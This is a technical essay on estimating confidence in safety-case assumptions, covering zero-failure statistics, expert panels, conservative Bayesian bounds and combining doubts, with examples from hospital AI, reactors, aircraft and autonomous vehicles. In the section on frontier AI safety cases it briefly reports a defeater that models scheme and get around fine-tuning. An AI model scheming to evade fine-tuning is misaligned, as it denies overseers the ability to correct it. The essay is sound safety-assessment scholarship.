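With service records, the assessor doesn't have to ask whether laboratory faults are realistic. She calculates the share of demands, or of operating time, for which the assumption held. The estimate is simple if she finds many violations, but often she finds none, which isn't enough to establish how often they occur.

Suppose the true rate of violations is *u* and the observations are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in *n* observations is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *u* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

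*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out, at the 95% level, only a disaster rate above 3%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the approximation very accurate when *n* is large.

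Suppose, again with invented figures, that an auditor draws 150 of the hospital's orders at random and finds that a pharmacist checked every one. The upper bound on the rate of skipped checks is 3/150, or 2%, which is just enough to support the assumption that pharmacists check at least 98 orders in 100. With one skipped check, she would need a sample of 236 orders to reach the same bound. No sample can support the stricter wording, "a pharmacist checks every order", because the bound never reaches zero.

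Showing high coverage takes far more observations. The two-unit design in Powell's comparison beat the four-unit design only if more than 99.94% of unit failures were crashes. By the rule of three, its designers would have to observe about 5,000 failures, all of them crashes, to support that figure at the 95% level. White wants the confidence level to match the importance of the claim. For a claimed failure probability of one in a billion, he accepts only a one-in-a-billion chance that the experiment's result is misleading. At that confidence level, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 21/*n*, so the designers would need to observe about 35,000 failures, again all crashes.

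Coverage also differs from the confidence level of a bound. The 95% bound means that if pharmacists skipped 2% of checks or more, an auditor would see a clean sample of 150 at most about one time in twenty. Coverage is the assessor's probability that the true rate is below 2%, and it depends partly on what she believed before the audit. Suppose, for simplicity, that she considers only two rates possible, 0.5% and 3%. If she thought them equally likely beforehand, the clean audit makes her 98% sure of the lower one. If she had been 90% sure of the higher one, perhaps because of what she had seen at a similar hospital, the same audit makes her 83% sure of the lower one.

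The observations must be independent. If the 150 orders came from five shifts, and pharmacists either check everything on a shift or let everything through, then the auditor has 5 observations, not 150, and the bound on the share of bad shifts is 45%. Assumptions about whole years also leave few observations to count. The designers of the protection system assumed that the plant would need it at most 10 times a year. Twenty years of records without a violation bound the share of bad years at 14%, and few plants have kept the same equipment and habits for that long.

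A log of approvals shows only that somebody clicked a button. The nurse worried that pharmacists would click without reading, and an audit of the log would not detect this.

The rule also gives deliberately pessimistic estimates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% level. Someone who compares an upper bound for one option with an ordinary estimate for another may choose the wrong option.

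### Building the assumption in

Designers can sometimes make an assumption true, which is better than measuring how often it holds. The GUARDS computer for spacecraft and railways relied on messages arriving within a fixed time. According to Powell, its designers justified this assumption by giving the units private channels, where no outside traffic could delay a message.

That option isn't available on the internet. MAFTIA, a European project on internet security from the early 2000s, had to tolerate intruders as well as faults, and its designers divided the system in two. Ordinary traffic went over the internet with no assumption about delay. Each machine also contained a small tamperproof component that communicated with those in other machines over a reserved channel. The designers still needed the strong assumption that messages arrive in time, but only for these components and their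 channel, which were small enough to protect.

Similarly, the hospital's software could block an order until a pharmacist has signed it, and block any model whose file differs from the tested one. The first restriction ensures that somebody signs every order, except in emergencies when staff bypass the software, but whether the pharmacist reads the order is as uncertain as before.

This method relies on an argument that the assumption can't fail, with no sample and often no number. The argument can be wrong, or the builders may not have built what it describes. In Delta-4, for example, the inter-replica protocol supported the system's tolerance of faults in applications that ran as several copies, and it had passed an independent formal verification. Avresky, Arlat and colleagues (1996), in *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance*, wrote down the protocol's expected behaviour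 as a set of logical assertions and generated from them a tree of all possible executions. Each path through the tree specified a state to bring the running software to, a fault to inject, and the outcome to expect. The tests revealed two faults in the fault tolerance that the verification had not caught.

These tests don't estimate coverage, because experimenters choose faults to exercise every path, however rare those faults are in service. The tests are useful for finding flaws in an argument that is supposed to have none. Two flaws in a verified protocol don't establish a flaw rate for verified protocols in general, but they are reason enough not to use a coverage of exactly 1.

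White combines the methods. In his seven-processor example, an argument from design covers the first two faults, since seven units can outvote two that behave arbitrarily. Field data supply the component failure rates, and fault injection tests detection and recovery. He adds that an argument from design needs a straightforward architecture, a condition that the lock on the hospital's ordering software could meet but the model that drafts the orders could not.

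### Asking experts

When engineers have nothing to sample and can't design the system so that the assumption holds, someone has to estimate the assumption's probability. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, thinks that engineers can't avoid making such estimates but make them with too little caution. He observes that when people explicitly invoke expert judgement about dependability, they often use it to support the hard parts of the argument, where the judgement itself most needs support.

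The usual test of such estimates is calibration. An assessor is well calibrated if the statements she makes with 90% confidence are true about nine times in ten. Psychologists have documented many ways in which people misjudge probabilities, and Strigini notes that even people trained in probability make serious mistakes when they rely on intuition instead of calculating. Yet some experts, and some whole categories of experts, are routinely quite good at such estimates, so there is no general answer to whether experts are well calibrated. Strigini would trust a particular judgement if the expert has enough relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. He says that safety cases seldom include an argument that the expert meets these conditions, and he doubts that such an argument would stand up in many important applications. Serious failures of critical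 systems are rare, so few experts get the chance to build such a record.

How an assessor asks the question also affects the answer. People judge probabilities much better when they can count events than when they have to reason abstractly. A pharmacist will probably give a better answer to "how many of your last 100 orders did you approve without opening the record?" than to "what is the probability that a check is inadequate?", though she may not answer honestly.

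Structured elicitation aims to get better estimates from a group of experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates in several rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and may revise their own. This is meant to help them correct oversights without simply deferring to the most senior person.

Bloomfield and colleagues tried a version of this with 12 experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety-related systems. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety-critical system from a European nuclear research project, then judged the probability that one of its safety functions would fail on demand. They judged it three more times, first after individually requesting more information, then after seeing the information everyone had requested, and finally after a Delphi discussion.

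Three of the experts gave the system a very high probability of failure. The others were about 90% confident that it met safety integrity level 2, a standard industrial category that requires an average of less than 1 failure in 100 demands. Yet their judgements implied an average probability of failure of 0.01, which is the upper limit for that category.

Both figures can be correct because the experts' uncertainty was lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the failure probability is 0.003 and a 10% chance that it is 0.073. Her average is 0.01, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the unlikely higher value. An assessor who asks only for a best guess, or only for a level of confidence, will miss how much that value contributes.

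The three doubters are harder to deal with. If each had put the failure probability at 0.1 and each of the other nine experts at 0.01, the plain average would be about 0.03, well outside level 2. Without the three, it would be 0.01. The experiment provided no true failure probability, so nobody can tell from it which figure is better. Bloomfield and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether lopsided distributions are plausible. Twelve people and one system are enough for that, but far too few to show that expert panels are accurate. Still, it seems significant that experts who shared the same information and discussed it disagreed so widely. A safety case that reported only the panel's average would hide this disagreement.

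### A panel of language models

Human panels are slow, and their answers are hard to reproduce. Many practitioners also distrust the numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Barrett and colleagues wanted probabilities for claims such as "the AI system will be taken offline within 1 day" of its safety case failing. That depends on whether executives would accept the losses from a shutdown, so it can't be tested in a laboratory. As an experiment, they replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst, and prompted it for a probability. They then gave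 the copies a summary of the answers and prompted them again, for up to five rounds or until the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted toward the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and the questions were all posted after 1 December 2023 and had since been resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated. Barrett and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to the panel, because the human forecasters made their predictions just before each question closed, with access to more than six months of extra news. The panel was also wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result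 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

This is weaker support than it appears. A forecaster who knows that 40% of the questions will resolve as "yes", and answers 40% to all of them, is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones will. A panel that avoids extremes can score well on calibration for a similar reason. The questions were also about public events. Many of those on which the panel differed most from the human forecasters concerned fast-moving political and organisational developments, and a decision to shut down a product is also an organisational development.

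They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a published safety case template for arguing that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of the defeaters a probability between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 points.

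Barrett and colleagues count this consistency in the method's favour. It does make the results reproducible, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training data, and different job titles don't make them independent, so any shared error will recur in every repetition. The weighting is also questionable, since a copy that never changes its answer gets more influence than one that revises its answer in response to a good argument. The seven answers are also so close together that they give little help in deciding which defeater to investigate first, which is what Barrett and colleagues wanted the numbers for. They suggest mixing models with human experts. The models could then propose reasons for doubt, and people with a record of good judgement could assess them.

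### Which method suits which assumption

Many assumptions need more than one method. For example, to compare its patients with those in the tests, the hospital needs both its own records and experts who can say which differences matter. The table marks in bold the assumptions that have no sampling frame. Any number the safety case gives for these is someone's opinion, even if it is stated precisely.

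| Assumption | Method | Sampling frame |
|---|---|---|
| A broken unit stops and sends nothing more | Fault injection, weighted by field data | Faults and activations, if their real mix is known |
| Pharmacists catch 9 dangerous drafts in 10 | Planted drafts | Dangerous drafts, if their real mix is known |
| Pharmacists check at least 98 orders in 100 | Audit of orders | Past orders, spread over many shifts |
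| Records are correct and current | Audit of records against patients | Current patients |
| The plant needs protection at most 10 times a year | Field records | Past years, with one observation from each |
| Messages arrive in time | Private channels, then fault injection | Faults in the channels |
| The model in use is the version tested | A software lock that compares the two | Not needed, since a direct check settles it |
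| Patients resemble those in the tests | Field records and expert judgement | Only for differences that someone has named |
| A piece of software contains no faults | Argument from design and expert judgement | **None** |
| An attacker lacks a certain ability | Expert judgement, repeated regularly | **None** |
| The developer would shut an unsafe system down within a day | Expert judgement | **None**, unless it has faced the choice many times |

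## How much can be claimed when an assumption may be false?

Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor rarely has to act, so its service record is little evidence of its reliability. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility that volunteered to test such software on a simulator. The simulator could generate different emergencies in the proportions expected in real operation, and the software had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure. The utility wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

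The minimum for that claim is slightly lower. The calculation behind the rule of three, with 1% in place of 5%, gives about 4,603 demands. A Bayesian assessor gets almost the same answer. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she believes about the failure probability before the test, and updates it on the results. If she begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *n* failure-free demands her confidence that the failure probability is below *p*₀ is

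1 − (1 − *p*₀)^(*n*+1),

and she reaches 99% at 4,602 demands.

Littlewood and Wright calculate that one failure raises the total number of demands the assessor needs from 4,602 to 6,635. If the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the developers have to fix the fault and run another 5,635 without a failure. Letting them restart the original test instead would be too lenient, because software that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 passes that test about once in 100 attempts, and developers who restart often enough will eventually pass. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method of that name, therefore replaces the claim "passed N tests" with the stricter claim of N failure-free demands in succession and no other failures.

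### What the test takes for granted

The figure of 99% depends on four assumptions:

- **The demands are representative.** Each kind of demand has to appear in the test as often as it will in service.
- **The demands are independent.** Littlewood and Wright call this an idealisation, but a reasonable one for a reactor, whose emergencies are likely to be far apart in time. It is less reasonable for a hospital, where one patient may need twenty similar orders in a week.
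- **The judge of failure is correct.** Testers call this judge the oracle. If a drafted order harms a patient a month later and nobody makes the connection, the oracle has counted a failure as a success.
- **The system stays the same.** Even a repair breaks this assumption.

Suppose the hospital follows up 4,602 of its AI system's drafted orders and finds that none harmed a patient. Its assessor used to give a probability of 0.90 to the safety case's assumptions. After some audits she has raised this to 0.95, which now also covers the four assumptions above. Multiplying coverage by conditional confidence, as in the formula derived earlier, gives

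0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405,

so her confidence that fewer than 1 order in 1,000 does harm is about 94%. She takes no credit for the chance that the claim is true even though an assumption is false.

More testing hardly helps. If she doubles the test to about 9,200 orders, her conditional confidence rises to 99.99%, but her total confidence rises only to 94.99%. Even a million orders would leave her total confidence just under 95%. An audit that raised coverage from 0.95 to 0.97 would raise it to 96% with no extra tests.

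### From confidence to a chance of failure

Someone assessing a whole hospital or power station needs a single failure probability for each system in it, but a claim such as "94% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000" contains two numbers. Littlewood and Wright suspect that, in practice, people treat 99% confidence as close enough to certainty and use 1 in 1,000 as if it were the true figure. They call this dangerously misleading, because there is still a 1% chance that the true figure is anywhere from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure.

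Bloomfield and colleagues worked out what the assessor can safely use instead. Suppose all she will say is that she has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is below *y*. The chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand is then the average of the failure probability over everything she considers possible. To make this average as large as her statement permits, put the failure probability at *y* if she is right and at 1 if she is wrong:

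P(failure) ≤ (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For the hospital, *x* is 0.0595 and *y* is 0.001, so the bound is 0.0604, or about 6%. This is 60 times the top claim's figure of 1 in 1,000. Of the 6 percentage points, 5 come from doubt about the assumptions, almost 1 comes from the limited number of tests, and less than a tenth of a point comes from the top claim's figure. With the assessor's original figures of 0.90 for coverage and 0.95 for conditional safety, the bound would be almost 15%.

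The formula also works backwards. Safety engineers sometimes argue that if they are very confident in 1 in 10,000, they can treat the more modest figure of 1 in 1,000 as certain. With *y* at 0.0001, the bound stays within 0.001 only if

*x* ≤ (0.001 − 0.0001) ÷ (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

so they need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. By the arithmetic of failure-free testing, that takes about 70,000 demands, even for an assessor who has no doubt about the assumptions. If she has any, the coverage of all the assumptions together must also be above 99.91%.

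Claiming a lower *y* helps little. Even if the engineers claim that the system never fails, so that *y* is zero, they still need 99.9% confidence. Their doubt always has to be smaller than the failure probability they want to use. For a target of 1 in 100,000, they would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues think nobody would believe an expert who claimed that much.

### Is certain failure too harsh?

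Few people would expect a system to fail on every demand just because one of its assumptions is false. If the hospital's records are less accurate than the safety case assumes, most orders will still be harmless. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that an assessor could use a failure probability below 1 if she were sure how wrong she might be, but they warn that such a limit is harder to defend. If the hospital's assessor is certain that at most 1 order in 10 does harm whatever goes wrong, her bound falls from 6% to about 0.7%, which is still seven times the top claim.

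Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to a new aircraft. Suppose its assessors are 99% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. Their bound is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the figure they claim. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so proving one in a trillion with the same confidence would leave the bound where it was. The Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima are their examples of how badly a careful assessment can occasionally turn out to be wrong.

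An assessor who can describe her beliefs in more detail doesn't need to assume the worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled such beliefs with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. They chose it partly because reactor safety studies often use it. The distribution is lopsided, so its average is higher than its most likely value. The ratio of the two is e^(1.5σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the failure probability.

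They placed the peak of the assessor's distribution at a failure probability of 0.003, in the middle of safety integrity level 2, which runs from 1 failure in 1,000 demands to 1 in 100. Then they widened the spread while keeping the peak fixed. When σ reaches about 0.9, the average failure probability is 0.01, the boundary with the next worse level, level 1, and the assessor is about 67% confident that the system meets level 2 or better. If she is any less confident, the average falls in level 1, even though her best guess is still in level 2.

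The 67% threshold assumes a log-normal distribution, and other shapes give different thresholds. For the panel of experts described earlier, it was about 90%. An assessor who doesn't specify a shape has to use the worst case and needs more than 99% confidence. IEC 61508, the standard that defines the levels, gives little guidance on confidence in them, but it requires at least 70% confidence in data on hardware failure rates. That 70% would just meet the log-normal threshold but fall well short of the other two.

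Assessors' informal remedy is to treat evidence for one level as support for the level below. Something similar happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the 1990s. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system without software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, but nobody recorded how confident they were in it or how confident they needed to be.

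### What failure-free operation adds

A single successful response to a demand also rules out the worst case, in which the system is certain to fail. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues called the bound of *x* + *y* − *xy* too conservative to be practical on its own, and calculated how it falls as successes accumulate.

Their method later became known as conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, and few experts can supply one without making up most of it. With their method, the assessor states only what she can justify, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. The analyst then considers every prior that fits her statement, updates each on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer.

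After *n* failure-free demands, the most pessimistic prior puts a probability of 1 − *x* on *y* and the remaining *x* on some higher value *z*. A very high *z* is no longer a threat, because such a system would probably have failed by now. A *z* close to *y* would do little harm. The worst value is in between, and after 50 failure-free demands in this example it is about 1 in 50. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

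[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] ÷ [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*].

The bound is 0.00057 when *y* = 0.0005, *x* = 0.01, *n* = 50 and *z* = 0.02. It was 0.0105 before the 50 demands, about 18 times higher. The table gives the bound in failures per 10,000 demands for three levels of prior confidence in the same claim of 5 failures per 10,000.

| Failure-free demands | 90% confident beforehand | 95% confident | 99% confident |
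|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 | 505 | 105 |
| 1 | 268 | 133 | 30 |
| 10 | 42 | 23 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The hospital's bound of 6% would likewise fall to about 0.12% after another 100 harmless orders.

However long the system runs, the bound never falls below *y*, because the assessor hasn't said how her confidence is spread over the values below it. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by letting her state a probability that the system has no faults. If she is 90% sure of that, and 99% sure of the original claim, 50 failure-free demands bring the bound down to about 1.2 per 10,000. They think experts would find this belief easier to justify than a belief in a tiny failure probability, since it could rest on a simple design and a formal proof. This approach suits a reactor's shutdown software better than an AI model that drafts medication orders,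 which nobody would expect to be right every time.

### When a perfect record is suspicious

These results remove doubts about problems that would show up as failures, but not doubts about the test itself, because Bishop and colleagues assume throughout that the demands are representative and the oracle is perfect. If the hospital's 5% doubt is mainly about whether its staff would recognise harm caused by a drafted order, another 100 orders without recognised harm should not reassure anyone, and the fall from 6% to 0.12% is unjustified.

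A long failure-free record can even lower confidence in a claim. Suppose an assessor thinks a system's failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and is 95% sure that the oracle works. If it doesn't, every demand will look like a success. Her confidence in the claim of 1 in 1,000 counts only the case where the oracle works and the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, so it starts at 48%. By Bayes' theorem, it rises to about 90% after some 700 failure-free demands, because a failure probability of 1 in 100 becomes very unlikely. It then falls to 86% after 4,602 demands and 9% after 46,000. By then, even a system with the lower failure probability would be expected to have failed four or five times, so a broken oracle is the more likely explanation.

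The ceiling of 95% was therefore generous, because it holds only if the test results leave the assessor's belief in the assumptions unchanged, and a long enough run of successes may lower that belief. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall when the doubt is about whether the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a practical reason for the fall: faulty test generation can also produce a long run of successes, and the assessor needs other evidence to rule it out. The hospital can get such evidence fairly easily by planting known dangerous drafts, as it did to test its pharmacists, and checking whether the people who judge the results notice them.

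An assessor who calls a prior conservative should also say for which question, because a prior that gives the worst answer to one question may not give the worst answer to another. Bishop and colleagues warn that an assessor can't calculate the chance of surviving the next *m* demands by taking her bound for a single demand and raising the corresponding success probability to the power *m*. She has to find the worst prior for that question separately. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) has since done this for failure-free operation.

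Coarse records cause a similar problem. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, but a log may record only that it made a mistake, not which kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still make a dangerously optimistic claim. Their analysis assumes that someone has labelled each decision correctly. Labelling a stop as unnecessary requires working out what would have happened if the car had driven on.

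### Claims that no test can reach

Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But they doubted whether anyone could show that software meets the requirement.

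Suppose an assessor has no relevant beliefs beforehand, and the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours, the assessor would first need to watch the software run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

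The assessor could make up the difference with strong prior beliefs if she has grounds for them. Littlewood and Strigini examine the usual grounds and find each of them too weak. One is the developer's track record. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and she knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short. Mathematical proof is stronger, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps a little. In one of their examples, the assessor wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but she can test it for only a thousand, so she essentially has to believe in those odds before testing begins.

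A strong prior reduces the evidence needed to show that a self-driving car is safe. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a type of self-driving car does at least as well, a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than this target still needs 69 million fatality-free miles. The prior cuts the required distance by three-quarters, but 69 million miles is still more than any developer could drive before putting cars on the road.

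The chance that an assumption is false limits what an assessor can claim. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that an assessor with no better option can count every violation of an assumption as a system failure. She could then claim one failure in a billion only if the assumptions were false less than once in a billion. The hospital's audit needed 150 orders to bound an error rate at 2%, and a similar audit would need about three billion orders to support a bound of one in a billion.

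Regulators have responded differently. At the time, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow claims better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to get it from separate safety systems. Civil aviation kept its target of one in a billion, but for software it asks manufacturers to show only that they followed good development practice, not that they met the target. Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed, though they admit that nothing better was available. Their objection is hard to answer with better statistics because the necessary evidence is missing.

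### Borrowing from the past, a little at a time

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* interprets aircraft certification as a series of smaller claims, so nobody has to establish on the first day that an aircraft will be safe for its whole life. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, too few to support a claim about the more than 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014. Combined with a good case that the software has no faults, the tests may support a claim about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

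In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues calculate how far ahead each claim can reach. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle's driving software has no dangerous fault, and the vehicle has operated for some time without a mishap. She wants to know the chance of a mishap if it now operates for five times as long. Let *s* be the probability that a faulty vehicle would have got through the past without a mishap. The chance that this one is faulty is then

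0.1*s* ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*s*),

and a faulty vehicle gets through the next period with a probability of *s*⁵. The worst value of *s* is about 0.69. A fault of that size had a good chance of staying hidden so far and will probably show itself soon. The vehicle has a 7% chance of being faulty, a faulty one has an 84% chance of a mishap, and the product is 6%. The assessor can therefore be 94% confident in five times as much operation as she has seen, whatever the failure rate of a faulty vehicle.

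The next table gives the belief in fault-freeness that she needs beforehand.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Past operation can add substantial confidence for a short step ahead, turning an initial belief of 0.67 into a confidence of 90%. It adds almost nothing for a hundredfold step, so the assessor's confidence stays close to her initial belief.

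A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. One year without a mishap then supports only about another 1.45 years, compared with five years at the same confidence for a fleet of fixed size. A manufacturer that wants to speed up production must accept a shorter period of cover or wait.

Under this approach, the first passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and the formulas don't account for this. The approach also requires some confidence that the system is fault-free, which can't be justified for many AI systems. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much of this confidence in a self-driving car on public roads. They instead use confidence that the car's accident rate is below some small value, which works almost as well, but only for a while. In their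 example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. She can treat it as if it might be fault-free for the first million kilometres of testing (100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres a month). After that, the accidents that even a good car would have begin to matter.

All of this assumes that the future resembles the past. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a new area where adverse scenarios are rarer (9% of the total instead of 14%). Even so, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area can replace only about 120 in the new one.

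## How is confidence combined across many claims and assumptions?

The hospital's assessor gave a single probability of 0.90 that all four of her assumptions hold. Judging a whole set of assumptions at once is hard, so she would probably judge each one separately and combine the results. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.96 that the patients resemble those in the tests, 0.97 that the records are correct, 0.98 that pharmacists check enough orders, and 0.99 that the model is the version tested. A full safety case may have hundreds of claims and assumptions, and the method of combining their probabilities can affect the result more than any individual probability.

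### Multiplying confidences or adding doubts

The product rule multiplies the probabilities:

P(all hold) = 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.903.

This is correct if the assumptions are independent, so that learning that one holds tells the assessor nothing about the others.

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the chances that each assumption is false. For two assumptions *A* and *B*,

P(*A* or *B* is false) = P(*A* is false) + P(*B* is false) − P(both are false).

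The last term can't be negative, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than the sum of the two doubts. Adding further assumptions one at a time gives the general rule:

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ is the doubt about assumption *i*. The hospital's doubts are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, which add up to 0.10, so the probability that all four assumptions hold is at least 0.90. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound is zero.

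This derivation does not require independence. The sum of the doubts is exact when no two assumptions can be false together. Independent assumptions are sometimes false together, and for them the product is exact. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that the bound assumes independent claims and that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. The mistake matters because the main reason to add doubts is that an assessor can do it without knowing how her assumptions are related.

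The probability that all the assumptions hold also can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. For the hospital, it is therefore between 0.90 and 0.96, and closer to 0.96 if the same causes tend to make several assumptions false together.

Multiplying the confidences and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% give nearly the same result when there are four small doubts. With 100 claims at 99% confidence each, the product is 37%, while the sum-of-doubts bound is zero.

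### A test on an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to one branch of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its parent claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for removing the model. Each subclaim has a side-claim about its evidence, and the step that joins them also has a side-claim, so the branch has seven components.

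In an illustrative example, the three subclaims have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, given their evidence. Their product is 0.43, and including the four side-claims reduces it to 0.2. The sum-of-doubts rule gives 0, because the doubts add up to more than 1.

They then asked how sure a developer would have to be of each component to reach 95% confidence in the branch. If all seven have the same probability *p*, the sum-of-doubts rule requires

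1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929,

and the product rule requires

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927.

Both come to about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the seven. The branch is also only a small part of the whole case. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

We can learn little about AI from the results of 0.2 and 0, since the inputs were illustrative. The 99.3% figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on those inputs. It follows from the number of components and the 95% target, provided that the claim needs every component.

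Barrett and colleagues also object that both rules penalise thoroughness, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the total. But if the parent claim always depended on the added claim, the doubt was already there and the shorter case was overconfident. The total can also fall because people assign too little confidence to each part. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of a claim and splits it into two parts, both of which it needs. She should be more than 90% sure of each part, perhaps 95%. If she gives each part 90% out of habit, her total falls to 81% even though she has learned nothing new.

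### From two rules to several

Both rules came from Assurance 2.0, whose developers, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), no longer recommend either for general use. Their report *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, dated 29 December 2025, found that the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument.

Their new method separates checking the logic from calculating confidence. Assessors first check that the argument is sound, which still requires every subclaim to be true. They then imagine every scenario that might be real and give each one a probability. Confidence in a claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is true. A subclaim adds confidence by ruling out scenarios in which the parent claim is false, so assessors need to know whether two subclaims rule out the same scenarios or different ones.

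Assessors start the calculation at the bottom of the argument. For evidence, they estimate the probability that the useful claim is true given the measurements. For an assumption, they or subject experts supply the probability that it holds. The assessors then work upwards, one step at a time.

### Side-claims

At each step, the assessors multiply their confidence in the combined subclaims by their confidence in the side-claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, they are 80% confident in a subclaim and 90% confident in its side-claim, and they apply a factor of 0.95 because the inference is not quite certain. Their confidence in the parent claim is

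0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684.

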